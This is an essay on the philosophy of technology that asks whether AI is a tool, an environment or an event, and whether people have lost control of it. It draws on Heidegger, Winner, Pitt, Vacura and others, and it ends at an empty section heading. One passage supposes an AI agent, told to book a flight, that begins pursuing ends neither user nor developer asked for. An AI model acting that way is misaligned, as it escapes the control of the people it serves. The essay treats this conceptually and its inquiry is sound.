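# AI as tool, environment or event: philosophical accounts of technology and the loss of control over it

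## The claim and its three parts

Philosophy of technology asks what technology is and how it affects the way people live, think and govern themselves. Much of the field begins by doubting the common-sense picture, in which a technology is a thing somebody made for a purpose. A person picks it up, uses it and puts it down again, and whether it does good or harm depends on that person. Many philosophers think this picture leaves out most of what is interesting. Writing, clocks, roads and electric light, which people don't put away after use, have changed what people want and what they expect of an ordinary day.

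In recent years several writers have extended this doubt to artificial intelligence (AI) and gone further. Their combined view is that technology is part of what makes human beings and their world what they are, that AI is something that happens to people rather than a tool they use, and that people no longer fully control it. Different writers defend different parts of this view, and the parts need different evidence.

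### Three theses

The *environment thesis* is about technology in general. It holds that technology forms the surroundings people live in and must adapt to, and that these surroundings help to make people what they are. L. M. Sacasas's newsletter essay *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (June 2026) applies the first idea to AI and calls it an environment that its users are already inside. *The Digital as an Ontological Environment* (2025), a polemical essay on an Italian website, uses the phrase "ontological environment" to describe digital technology as a whole rather than AI specifically.

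The *event thesis* is about AI alone. In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, Tobias Rees (2025) calls AI a "profound philosophical event", arguing that it breaks the modern distinction between humans and machines. Angela Arsena calls AI an event of thought in *Contro il dominio del calcolo*, an article in the Italian education journal *Paideutika*.

"An event and not a tool" makes two claims about AI, and a writer can accept that AI is not a tool without accepting that it is an event. The historian Yuval Harari has said on television that AI is not a tool but an agent, a remark that Anoush Margaryan (2025) quotes and rejects in *AI is not an agent*. Sacasas denies that AI is a tool because he thinks it is an environment. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, argues against the idea that AI develops along one continuous line, treating the passage from tool to agent as a technical rupture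 and listing the ontological rupture separately. The three alternatives to "tool" are therefore agent, environment and event, and an argument for one does not establish the others.

The word "event" also has a weak sense, which covers anything that happens, and a strong sense, which covers only what changes what is possible or thinkable. Only the strong sense makes the thesis worth arguing about. Marc Heimann (2026), in *Violent Hermeneutics*, calls language models only a "weak technical event". The science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder (2026), in *Where Do You Make the Cut?*, leans the other way and asks whether AI is doing something to people that they have no language to describe.

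The *control thesis* has an older and more political history. An open letter of March 2023, quoted in Ill Will's *End of Technics*, asked for a six-month halt to AI research. One sentence describes both laboratories in an "out-of-control race" and systems that not even their creators can reliably control, which are different complaints. A company loses control over an AI system when the system acts outside the limits its developer or operator set. A society loses control over a technology when it can no longer see, steer, stop, reverse or answer for the way people develop and use it. This second loss can happen even while every system does exactly what its owner wants.

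The claim that "people no longer fully control it" describes the present, whereas a warning about losing control is a forecast. An independent United Nations panel of 40 experts gave such a warning in July 2026, in a preliminary report that acknowledges a danger of "losing control" of AI, according to elDiarioAR's *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA*, an interview with one of the panel's members, the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Coeckelbergh himself thinks that apocalyptic talk of machines taking over is a problem in its own right, and perhaps a bigger one than the technical limits of today's software. The word "fully" is also a problem, because it is hard to name a widely used technology, even the bicycle, that anyone ever fully controlled. To be interesting, the claim has to mean that people have markedly less control over AI than they had over earlier technologies, or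 less than they need.

### Why one thesis does not bring the others with it

A city's water supply is an environment in the full everyday sense. Where the pipes run affects where people can build, and the state of the water affects how many fall ill. Few residents think about it, and none can do without it for long. Yet this technological environment is under tolerable control, and on an ordinary day it is not an event. Engineers test the water, a regulator sets standards and prices, and voters can remove the politicians who appointed the regulator. The supply can go badly wrong, but when it does, people know where to look for those responsible.

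A runaway lorry is the reverse case. When its brakes fail on a hill, the driver literally loses control, but the lorry is still a tool. Somebody built it to carry goods, and it will carry them again after a repair. The brake failure doesn't change anyone's idea of what is real or possible.

An eclipse happens to people without their using it, and it involves no technology. Nobody has lost control of an eclipse, because nobody ever controlled one. The control thesis requires an earlier period of control, and showing only that AI "befalls" people does not establish that there was one. An event in the strong sense can also be under the control of the people it happens to. A country that adopts a new constitution by referendum deliberately changes what its citizens can do and claim.

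Actual positions on AI are mixed in the same way. In *Discorso Papa G7* (2024), his June address to the G7 leaders, Pope Francis said that AI is first of all a tool and that its benefits and harms will depend on its use. He also spoke of a "techno-human condition", meaning that human beings have always dealt with their surroundings through the tools they made, and that nobody can separate their history from the history of those tools. He thus combined an instrumental view of AI with a version of the constitutive claim about technology. The two are compatible as long as the constitutive claim concerns the long run of human history and the instrumental view concerns each new application. They begin to conflict if AI is one of the tools that will shape the people who decide how to use it.

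Rees accepts the event thesis but is not pessimistic about control. Rees imagines a private AI system on a person's own device that shows its owner which habits constrain them and helps them break free. On this account, the event could give people more control over their lives.

The theses may still be connected in the case of AI, but anyone who infers one from another needs an extra premise. The most common inference is from environment to loss of control. Its usual premise is that people can stand over a tool but cannot stand outside a system, a contrast that Sacasas takes from the social critic Ivan Illich. The water supply suggests that this does not hold as a general rule, because engineers run the waterworks even though they drink the water too. A defender could reasonably reply that clean water does not affect the engineers' judgement, whereas AI, on Sacasas's view, affects the judgement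 people would need to govern it. If so, the waterworks is a poor model for AI. Whether he is right is partly an empirical question, and his anecdotes about colleagues who feel their judgement slipping do not settle it.

### The vocabulary

An artefact is an object that somebody made for a purpose, such as a needle, a bridge or a spreadsheet. Technique is the skilled practice of reaching an end by chosen means. The Italian philosopher Massimo Cacciari (2025) ties it to a project, in which people work out the means to a definite end and may then build those means themselves. He adds that theory guides the practice, which he thinks distinguishes human technique from the way a few primates adapt objects they find. In translated philosophy, "technique" often has a broader meaning, because the Italian *tecnica* and the French *technique* can also mean technology as a whole.

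A technological system is the set of artefacts, people, organisations and rules that must work together for any one artefact to be much use. A car, for example, is an artefact that belongs to a system of roads, petrol stations, driving licences and insurers. A chatbot needs chip factories, data centres and power stations, as well as the writing of millions of people who never agreed to contribute. Some of the disagreement over whether AI is a tool arises because one side is considering the program on the screen and the other is considering the rest of the system.

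"Technology" is the hardest of these words to define. Sacasas notes that its all-inclusive sense became common only around the middle of the twentieth century, and he quotes the historian Leo Marx, who held that technology as such "makes nothing happen". Marx thought that people have come to treat an abstract noun as an agent, which lets citizens avoid decisions that are theirs to make. His complaint applies to all three theses, because a claim about what technology does to people should still make sense once we specify which machines, companies and laws it refers to.

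A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns statistical relations between pieces of text from a very large body of writing and uses them to produce new text one piece at a time. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software, for example by searching the web or running code, without a person approving each step. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model.

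*Ontic* concerns particular things and facts, while *ontological* concerns what it is for anything to be, or to count as real, at all. For example, it is an ontic fact that a hospital has bought a program for sorting patients. Someone might say that, after some years, the staff treat only what the program has a field for as real in a patient. That is an ontological claim, and a much bolder one. In *The Ontology of Technology Beyond Anthropocentrism and Determinism* (2022), Vincent Blok proposes that inventions at the ontic level have an ontological impact. The philosopher Iain Thomson, writing on Martin Heidegger, describes technology as a historical mode of "ontological disclosure", roughly a way in which things show up as what they are during a particular age.

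A change can be very big without being ontological. An earthquake, for example, can destroy a city without changing anyone's understanding of what a city is. Looser writing often uses "ontological" to mean just "very big". *The Digital as an Ontological Environment* calls the digital shift "not evolutionary but ontological" but doesn't say what would count against that claim.

The other pair is cause and constitution. A mason causes an arch and the stones constitute it, so the arch can stand without the mason but not without the stones. Showing that technology has large effects on people is therefore not enough to establish the constitutive claim about technology. Church Life Journal's *What Is Man That AI Is Mindful of Him* illustrates that claim with spiders, whose webs extend their sense of vibration and evolved together with it. The example is a good one, but it contains both relations.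 Webs and senses shaped each other over millions of years, which is a causal relation. The constitutive point is that the web is now part of how the spider senses anything beyond its own body.

It also matters what the technology constitutes. *More than a tool* recalls the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind man who, with practice, stops noticing his stick as an object and feels the ground at its tip. The stick is then part of his reach. If he loses it, he loses that reach but is still the same man. It takes a further argument to show that a technology is part of what a human being is, and not only part of a capacity.

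### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters in practice because people who say that AI is just a tool usually go on to advise using it well. According to Olivier Lefebvre, writing on generative AI, calling something "just a tool" assumes that it is neutral, that it stays under its user's control, and that its effects depend only on how it is used. If all of that is true, "use it well" is complete advice. This is nearly the case with hammers, because once people have learned to use them properly and not to hurt anyone with them, a society has few decisions left to make about them.

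AOC's *En finir avec la neutralité de l'IA*, an article in a French journal of ideas, observes that a society which wants cars must still decide whether it wants them fast, powerful or heavy. Drivers cannot settle that by driving carefully. The article raises similar questions about AI: whether systems should give people access to their sources, whether they should let anyone build a bomb, whether society wants to control the training data so that the systems reproduce fewer biases, and how much energy they should consume. Users can have opinions on these questions, but they cannot settle them by using a chatbot conscientiously.

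Using a technology can also change the user's goals. In the elDiarioAR interview, Coeckelbergh gives the example of a walk through Madrid. Two people who find their way while talking are there for the conversation and the place. A walker who follows the phone becomes, as Coeckelbergh puts it, the cursor on the map. Advice on using the map well would help that walker arrive sooner but would not address the change in purpose. The case is mild, because the walker can put the phone away and will probably know what was missing. The example therefore shows that a device can change someone's goals, but not that they are unable to change them back.

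The advice to "use it well" also does not help people who do not use AI at all. Lefebvre himself thinks that AI belongs to a technical system and that adopting it changes the society. A student who never opens a chatbot still sits examinations that teachers redesigned because other students use them.

Margaryan accepts all this and still calls AI a tool. She argues that it *should* remain a tool firmly under human control, which is more a demand on designers and lawmakers than a description of what they have built. She also warns that people may come to depend on the logic that AI tools encode, which would harm their autonomy and their relations with others. That warning is hard to reconcile with the view that tools are neutral. She is better understood as rejecting the neutrality thesis while keeping the word "tool" for political reasons, and she asks for much more than careful use.

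Giving up on "use it well" can lead to worse advice, which is to adapt. Lefebvre lists as a commonplace of the debate the remark that it is too late because young people already use AI. Lelio Demichelis (2025), in *Carlo Galli e il controllo della tecnica*, recalls the motto of the 1933 Chicago world's fair, that science discovers, industry applies and man conforms, and he sees this habit of conforming as a denial of freedom and democracy. Anyone who concludes that people can only adjust to AI because it is an environment has assumed the control thesis without arguing for it. People can also change an environment, as cities with cholera in the water could by rebuilding the waterworks instead of just telling each resident to drink carefully or get used to the disease.

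## What makes something a tool

Anyone who denies that AI is a tool first has to say what a tool is. The common answer is the instrumental view, which defines a technology as a means to ends that people set independently of it. Heidegger accepted this answer as correct but thought it missed what matters most about technology. The view implies three conditions that we can check case by case. First, a tool serves an end that somebody set beforehand. Second, its users can give it up at a loss they can bear. Third, any good or harm it does results from how a person used it, and that person could have used it differently.

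### Five cases

A hammer is clearly a tool. The carpenter wants the boards joined before picking it up, puts it back afterwards, and bruises a thumb only by swinging it badly.

A gun also serves a prior end, and its owner can lock it in a cabinet. It is less clear whether a gun meets the third condition. *On Guns and other Devices* points out that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly, even for residents who have never been shot at. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further and argues that a gun turns its holder into a potential gunman before any shot is fired. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller tests this claim against two people's experiences. He carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun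 as a teenager made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Carrying a gun can evidently change a person, but whether it does depends a lot on the setting.

The mechanical clock counts as a tool for anyone who wants to time a boiling egg. It fits the description less well when we consider its effects over a few centuries. Once employers pay by the hour and trains leave by the minute, a man who throws away his watch still has to live by clock time. Clocks also helped to create some of the ends they now serve, since hardly anyone could have aimed to be punctual to the minute before clocks showed minutes.

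People cannot put a road network aside as they can a hand tool, because houses, shops and hospitals are located along the roads. Miller's example is Maastricht, where planners wanted to replace a polluting highway through the city with a tunnel but met obstacles in the local traffic system, legal rules and drivers' habits. He counts the attempt as a failure, but the tunnel opened in 2016, so the case is better evidence that roads are slow and expensive to change than that people are stuck with them.

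A large language model meets the first two conditions when someone uses it to summarize a lease and closes the window after reading the summary, but it does not clearly meet the third. *More than a tool* notes that such models pick up social biases from their training text, sometimes amplify them, and produce false statements that look credible. A careful user may catch these faults but did not cause them. The false statements differ from a loose hammer head, which can also injure a careful user, because they come from the same statistical process as the true ones, whereas a manufacturer can fix the head without changing the rest of the hammer.

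Whether something meets the first two conditions therefore depends on whose tool we mean. A road is nearly a tool for a driver on a given morning, but it isn't one for the town. The same may be true of AI.

### Pitt's defence of neutrality

According to the neutrality thesis, artefacts have no values of their own, and good or harm comes only from their use. Joseph Pitt, a pragmatist philosopher, gave the thesis an unusually full defence in 2014, under the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". He accepts that builders have aims and values but denies that these become part of the things they build.

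As Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument, values are in an artefact in an interesting sense only if we can identify them by examining it, and we can't. Pitt asks his opponents to point to the value in the drawing of an overpass. The drawing gives the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it shows that the first number reflects prejudice and the second only engineering. Examining the finished structure doesn't help either. A football stadium means prestige to a university president and a step towards a professional career to a player, so it is unclear whose values it would contain. Some opponents claim instead that every design reflects somebody's choices. Pitt agrees, but replies that every human decision reflects values, so this doesn't set technology apart. He also suspects that people blame machines to excuse themselves.

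Pitt's position is easier to defend than its slogan. Opponents of gun control use the slogan, but someone who accepts the thesis can still think that guns make a country more dangerous and want to ban them. The thesis only requires that the ban be justified by what people will do with guns.

Miller's first reply concerns Pitt's definition of a value. Pitt treats a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, one that moves them to act, and a bridge could hardly contain a value in that sense. Miller instead calls a value anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. On his test, an artefact embodies a value if its function favours that value, if the function needs certain physical features, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. His example is the city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from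 lying down. The bench might fail the last condition, since a council could answer that the bars help elderly people to stand up, and we would then have to find out whether they do.

Miller also denies that embodied values are trivial, because the things that embody them last. The builders of the New York subway could have planned for wheelchairs but didn't. Adding access now would mean digging up much of the system and moving water, power and communication lines, so the stairs remain even under a later city government with entirely different values.

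Miller's most disturbing case comes from Eric Katz's work on the Nazi death camps. The furnaces had extra chambers for speed, lacked ornament and mixed the ashes of different bodies, since no mourners would come for them. Miller argues that if such furnaces were neutral, engineers would have to weigh their possible good uses against the bad. It is not clear that this follows, because a defender of neutrality can refuse to build something whose only likely use is murder. But the furnaces do show that the instrumental view and the neutrality thesis are separate claims. They were means to an end that people had already set, as the instrumental view requires, yet their design suited them to that end and hardly any other.

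### Winner, Moses and the low bridges

The overpass in Pitt's challenge comes from the best-known argument on the other side. Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, outside New York City, many with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who directed the building of the region's roads and parks for decades, supposedly wanted them too low for buses so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would stay away from Jones Beach, the seaside park he had created. If this is right, Moses built a racial policy into the overpasses, and it would remain in effect after he was gone.

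Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced Winner's story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, where Caro relied on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, recalled an instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled noticing a low bridge and measuring eleven feet at the kerb of the next one. Koppelman had inferred the motive from the height, so only Shapiro's memory supports it directly. Joerges found no earlier source.

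Joerges also found ordinary reasons for the bridges' low height. American parkways generally excluded buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles, and the only exception he knew of was the road to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon. Engineers told him that it would have cost a great deal to build higher bridges for traffic that was banned anyway. People could also reach the shore without using the parkways. Long Island had had a railway since 1877, and ordinary roads ran parallel to the parkways and across them.

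The other routes are good evidence that the bridges alone kept nobody off the beach. The ban on buses is weaker evidence about Moses's motive. It gives an innocent explanation of the bridges' height, but someone who wanted to exclude buses for good would also have had a reason to build low, since lifting a ban is much easier than raising two hundred bridges. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist" who never pursued explicitly racist schemes, and he reports that Moses vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, for reasons that remain in dispute. Joerges (1999) denied in *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, a reply to critics, that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. Moses's intention seems unproven, and Winner's readers seem to have overstated the bridges' effect.

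They have also changed the story. Joerges compares it to a game of Chinese whispers, in which each author passes on a slightly different version. Winner (2020), in *The whale and the reactor*, puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, but in Joerges's account that is a different road, built alongside the parkways to relieve congestion. Miller assumes the story is true for the sake of argument. But if the engineers' reasons are good, the bridges fail the last clause of Miller's test, because their height has another reasonable justification.

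### What is left of Winner's argument

Without the bridges, Winner loses his only clear case of a designer who hid a policy in a structure. He had already written, in a passage that Joerges quotes, that the most important cases go beyond the categories of "intended" and "unintended". One of them is the mechanical tomato harvester, which university researchers in California developed to save labour. The machine was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. This counts as a political result even if nobody plotted against small farmers.

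In Miller's cases of colour film and the webcam, customers with dark skin used the product correctly but got worse results because of decisions made before the sale. Early colour film contained many pigments for light skin and few for dark, and laboratories calibrated their prints against a photograph of a white woman. A widely watched video showed a Hewlett-Packard webcam that followed a white woman's face but did not follow a Black man's.

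Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022) adds a reason not to look for intentions at all. The architects of Haussmann's Paris built back stairs to keep servants apart from their employers. They never anticipated that students would later use the stairs, but the stairs still kept people apart.

Joerges's general reply to such cases is that buildings and devices get their power from authorisation, meaning the rules about who may use them and who may speak for them, and only rarely and trivially from their shape. This explains the parkways, where the law excluded buses before the bridges did, but not the subway. No rule forbids wheelchair users to take the train at a station without a lift, but the stairs are enough to prevent them.

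The other half of Winner's essay argues, less convincingly, that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular political order. His leading example is nuclear energy, but France has produced most of its electricity from nuclear power for decades and still changes its governments by election. A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend, since a reactor does need strict discipline and guards inside the plant.

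So the part of the argument that survives challenges the third condition. An artefact can favour some people over others for a long time, whatever its designer intended and however carefully people use it. That is enough to reject the neutrality thesis as a general rule. The first condition is unaffected, because the harvester and the subway still serve ends that people set. In 2020 Winner restated his aim as a question, "What in the world are we making here?", to ask whenever a new technology arrives.

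### Vacura's five stages

*More than a tool*, by the Prague philosopher Miroslav Vacura, classifies technologies by how they mediate between people and the world and by how independently they work. Film, harvesters and stairs, for example, do not act by themselves.

| Stage | What is new | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extends a limb | Hammer, dentist's probe |
| 2 | Redirects or multiplies force | Lever, pulley |
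| 3 | Has its own source of power | Steam engine, crane, traditional car |
| 4 | Has its own control system | Industrial robot, rule-based AI |
| 5 | Learns through large neural networks | Language models |

A hypothetical sixth stage would be technology with consciousness, which Vacura thinks present systems lack. He treats the stages as ideal types that overlap and coexist. They have to overlap to accommodate the mechanical clock, which has its own power source, a falling weight or a spring, and an escapement that regulates its motion without human help. The clock therefore had features of both the third and fourth stages centuries before the computers that Vacura associates with the fourth.

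His conclusion openly assumes that tools are not neutral and actively shape perception and action. He does argue for the break between the fourth and fifth stages, which matters more for AI. Every movement of a traditional industrial robot has a cause that an engineer can identify and reflects a person's intention. Nobody can fully reconstruct why a neural network with trillions of connections produced a given output, and its designers can't plan for every result. People therefore cannot trust such a system the way they trust a crane, and Vacura infers that it goes beyond the classical idea of a tool as an extension of the body or of human intention.

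The difference is real, but it may not be as sharp as Vacura makes it. He describes fourth-stage systems as completely transparent, which is true in principle, but Miller's account of old software suggests that it is often false in practice. Companies run programs whose authors have left, and programmers find code that nobody can explain and nobody dares to delete. Vacura also exaggerates how unpredictable neural networks are. In his discussion he writes that we can predict them only probabilistically, but in his conclusion he calls them "fully unpredictable", which would mean that nobody could use one even to translate a letter.

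The larger gap is in the step from being opaque to not being a tool. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and it was a good means of treating a headache. A user needs a means to be reliable enough, and understanding it is only one way to establish that. Vacura's standard also shifts along the scale. At the first stage, a tool is something its user feels through, like the probe. The industrial robot doesn't meet that standard, since it works with nobody holding it, yet he still counts it as a tool because people planned what it does. The lack of such a plan becomes decisive only at the fifth stage. AI's place at the top is therefore partly argued for and partly a result of ranking technologies by independence.

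His own answer to the question is milder than his conclusion suggests. He writes that AI systems are tools in the same sense as trained dogs, a comparison he borrows from the philosopher John Sullins. We breed and train dogs for our purposes, but they keep some independence and are never wholly predictable.

### Normal technology, product or agent

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), makes the most developed recent case for treating AI as a tool. They use "normal" to mean that AI is not like a new species and that its effects will arrive only as fast as firms, professions and laws adapt, which they expect to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor, and they added in a follow-up guide later in 2025 that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable. They distinguish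 progress in methods, the building of useful products, and adoption. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

Electricity is a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but it fails the second condition of a tool as clearly as the roads do, because a society could not stop using it. When they call AI a tool, they are thinking mainly of control. They hold that people can and should remain in charge of AI, and that this requires no drastic new policy. Their claim that people should remain in charge is a demand, like Margaryan's, but their claim that people can is a prediction, and evidence about how AI systems behave and how institutions respond to them could refute it.

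The Catholic Church also calls AI a tool, but for different reasons. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, holds that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, and that only human beings are moral agents. It also holds that technological products reflect the outlook of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them, so it does not call AI neutral. In his earlier G7 address, Pope Francis called AI a special kind of tool. He explained that a knife is under the control of the person holding it, while an AI system can adapt to its task and make its own choices about how to reach the goal.

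In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Harari argues that AI is an agent rather than a tool because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. Earlier inventions, he argues, left the decisions to people, however powerful they were. A printing press could not write a book, and an atom bomb could not choose which city to destroy or design a better bomb.

Harari's examples show that AI does something presses and bombs could not. Whether this makes it an agent *instead of* a tool depends on what "agent" means. Many AI systems are now agents in the engineers' sense, which requires only that they work without approval for each step. In a stronger sense, an agent has ends of its own, as a person does. Only having such ends would keep a system from being a means to somebody else's. Vacura similarly distinguishes operational autonomy, the ability to work without direct supervision, from independence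 from human practices and norms. Harari's examples support the claim that AI has operational autonomy, but they do not establish that it is independent of human practices and norms.

### Aristotle's animate instrument

For Aristotle, an instrument can act on its own judgement. In the *Politics* he divides instruments into lifeless ones, such as a ship pilot's rudder, and living ones, such as the pilot's lookout. The lookout scans the water, decides what counts as a danger and calls out, in service of a voyage whose destination he did not choose. Aristotle also imagines a shuttle that weaves by itself, obeying an order or anticipating it, and he classes it as an instrument too. He compares it with the self-moving tripods in Homer and writes that, with such instruments, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves.

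If Aristotle is right, something can act without step-by-step instruction and still be a tool. The passage belongs to his defence of slavery, however, and his main example of a living instrument is the slave. Enslaved people had ends of their own, which their masters ignored or suppressed. Aristotle partly admits this difficulty in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes that one cannot be friends with a slave as a slave but can be as a human being. Calling something an instrument therefore describes the role it fills for somebody and leaves open what else it is.

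The lookout also shows which condition can fail when an instrument has judgement. He meets the first, because the pilot set the end, but he may well fail the third. If he falls asleep or mistakes a rock for a whale, the ship can be lost even though the pilot used him exactly as one uses a lookout. The pilot may still have to answer for the loss, but that would be for relying on the lookout, and a pilot who knows this will sometimes check the water himself.

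The same holds for an AI agent that is told to book a cheap flight and chooses which sites to search. It remains a means to the traveller's end as long as its intermediate steps serve that end and the traveller can take the task back. If it starts to pursue something that neither the traveller nor the developer asked for, it fails the first condition as well, and the word "tool" would then describe only what somebody had hoped it would be.

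## Heidegger on technology as a way of seeing the world

A hammer meets all three conditions of the instrumental view, so it is a hard case for anyone who thinks this view leaves something out. In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger argued that even a hammer depends on something that is not a tool, namely a world in which hammering makes sense. His best-known essay on technology, from a quarter of a century later, adds that this world can change as a whole, and that in the modern age everything in it has come to look like a resource.

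### The hammer and its workshop

Heidegger thinks that people usually encounter things first by using them, whereas philosophers had often assumed that people first perceive an object, with its weight and colour, and then find a use for it. Someone leaving a room reaches for the latch without inspecting it. A carpenter who is hammering well thinks about the shelf and hardly notices the hammer. Heidegger calls things used in this way *ready-to-hand*, and he argues that nobody can discover this feature by staring, because even a close look at a hammer doesn't show what hammering is.

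Heidegger adds that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as a single item of equipment. A pen is a pen only alongside ink, paper, a table, a lamp and a room to write in, and we take in the room as a place to live or work before we pick out anything in it. The connections also extend beyond the room. A shoe is connected to leather, hides and the animals that somebody raised, and to the person who will wear it. When we roof a railway platform we take account of rain, and when we use a clock we take account of the position of the sun. Heidegger uses *world* to mean the context in which all these connections make sense, rather than the sum of the things in it.

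The chains of purpose end in what Heidegger calls a *for-the-sake-of-which*. *Some Terminology in Being and Time*, an online glossary, describes this as a way of being somebody, such as a student or a mother. It differs from a goal because nobody can finish it. The carpenter hammers to fasten boards, fastens boards to make a shelf, and does all of it for the sake of being a carpenter. This is a problem for the first condition of a tool, that somebody sets the end independently of the means. A person can want to join two boards without having any particular hammer in mind, but there would be no such thing as being a carpenter if there were no hammers, saws or planes. The instrumental view therefore fits a single tool better than it fits equipment as a whole.

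People mostly overlook this context until something breaks. Heidegger writes that when a tool fails, the worker suddenly sees what it was for, and with it the whole workshop, which had been familiar all along. Office staff have the same experience when the network goes down and they find out how much of their work depended on it.

Heidegger's hammer example shows that a tool needs purposes and surroundings, but not that it needs an elaborate technological system. A walker who cracks a nut with a stone relies on very little other equipment. The example also does not suggest that the world of the workshop is harmful, or that the carpenter has lost control of it.

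### From the silver chalice to the Rhine

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, a 1953 lecture published in 1954, Heidegger begins by accepting the instrumental definition as correct, even for a jet aircraft or a hydroelectric plant. But he objects that a correct statement may miss what is essential, as when someone describes a funeral as a meeting in a cemetery.

To find out what the definition misses, Heidegger asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and he turns to the traditional list of four causes. His example is a silver chalice, which owes its existence to the silver, the form of a chalice, the religious rite it will serve and the silversmith. Modern readers tend to count only the silversmith as a cause. Heidegger thinks that for the Greeks all four together let something appear that had not been there before. He calls this *bringing-forth*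 and regards it as a way of *revealing*, his term for any way in which things come to appear as what they are. A craftsman's skill lies first in seeing what the silver can become and only then in working it, so Heidegger concludes that technology is a way of revealing.

Heidegger's claim that Aristotle had no concept of the cause that brings about an effect is doubtful, because the *Physics* lists the source of a change as one of the four causes and gives the example of a father as the cause of his child. A weaker form of Heidegger's conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. Nobody can make a chalice without already seeing metal as something to shape and the rite as something that deserves a vessel. Making therefore involves a way of seeing things, but it would take further argument to show that this is the essence of technology.

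Heidegger says that modern technology also reveals, but by *challenging* nature to supply energy that people can extract and store. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing. A mining company treats a stretch of land as a deposit of coal. People stockpile the coal until they need its heat to make the steam that keeps a factory running.

Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The river's pressure turns turbines, which drive generators, which feed current into a network that sends it wherever customers want it. For centuries a wooden bridge had joined the banks and left the river as it was. The plant reverses this relation by making the river part of its own system, as a supplier of water power. Heidegger imagines someone replying that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and answers that perhaps it is, but only as a sight that the holiday industry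 keeps ready for tour groups. He calls whatever stands by for use in this way *standing reserve*. An airliner on the runway is also standing reserve, with every part ready for take-off.

Storage cannot be what separates old technology from new. Medieval millers dammed streams to make ponds so that they could grind when they had grain, while the power stations on the Rhine between Lake Constance and Basel hold back very little water. Heidegger's earlier book, *Being and Time* (1927), makes the distinction even less clear. There he writes that "the river is water-power" and the wood a forest of timber, but he is describing everyday dealings with things and does not suggest that they are peculiarly modern. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Between Technē and Technology* (1984), asks whether the book's account of equipment criticises the technological understanding of things or prepares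 the way for it. Dreyfus describes a technological world as one in which equipment increasingly fits together in a single totality. Heidegger's writing room, where each item is what it is through its relation to the others, looks like a small version of that totality.

A defender can still claim that the modern way of seeing drives out the others. In the same passage of *Being and Time*, Heidegger says that people who see only timber and water power miss the nature that moves them as landscape. By 1953 he thinks that people are losing this second way of seeing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains the worry in terms of value, as losing the ability to see a forest as sacred rather than as a supply of wood. The worry is reasonable, but Heidegger exaggerates when he writes that *everything* now stands in reserve. People who live by the Rhine still swim in it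 and sing about it without thinking of its hydraulic pressure.

### Why the will cannot master it

Heidegger agrees that people treat the river as a reserve when they build dams and sell the electricity, but he denies that they control how reality shows itself to them in the first place. He describes a forester who measures felled timber on the paths his grandfather walked. The forester works for a timber trade that supplies cellulose for paper, which goes to newspapers and magazines that shape public opinion. He is part of this order whether he knows it or not. Heidegger takes the phrase "human resources" as a sign that people are becoming standing reserve themselves, though never completely, because they also take part in ordering things as reserve.

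Heidegger uses the word *enframing* (in German *Gestell*, ordinarily a frame or rack) for whatever leads people to see and order everything in this way. Enframing is neither a machine nor a property common to all machines, the way being a tree is common to oaks and birches. Heidegger infers that people cannot control it by using machines better. Anyone who wants to master technology is treating it as one more thing to regulate and secure, and regulating and securing are the main features of enframing.

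For Heidegger, enframing is a way of seeing that nobody ever controlled, so there was no earlier control to lose. It does not depend on a machine going beyond its operator's limits or a society losing the ability to steer an industry. A power station with a safe dam, honest inspectors and fair prices shows enframing as fully as one whose dam is about to burst. Heidegger even denies that machines are autonomous, since they owe their place to the system that orders them. Citing him as proof that AI has escaped its makers is therefore a misreading.

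The weakest step in Heidegger's argument is from the claim that nobody made this way of seeing to the claim that nobody can deliberately change it. In the eighteenth century, British merchants shipped and insured enslaved Africans as cargo, which is as clear a case of treating people as standing reserve as any. Abolitionists organised petitions, boycotts and lawsuits for decades, and a large part of the public came to see the trade differently. Heidegger could reply that the campaigners were responding to a change that had already begun. But he could say that about any successful campaign, so the reply gives no evidence for his claim.

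Heidegger writes that enframing is "never a fate that compels", so he does not conclude that people are helpless. He rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the devil's work. He fears that people will forget that ordering is only one way of revealing. Someone who recognises enframing as a way of revealing already understands that there could be others, and Heidegger quotes the poet Hölderlin's line that a saving power grows where the danger is. Art interests him because it can reveal things differently. The Greeks used the word *techne* for both craft and fine art, and Hölderlin's hymn to the Rhine presents the river differently from an engineer's plans.

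### Thomson on generative AI

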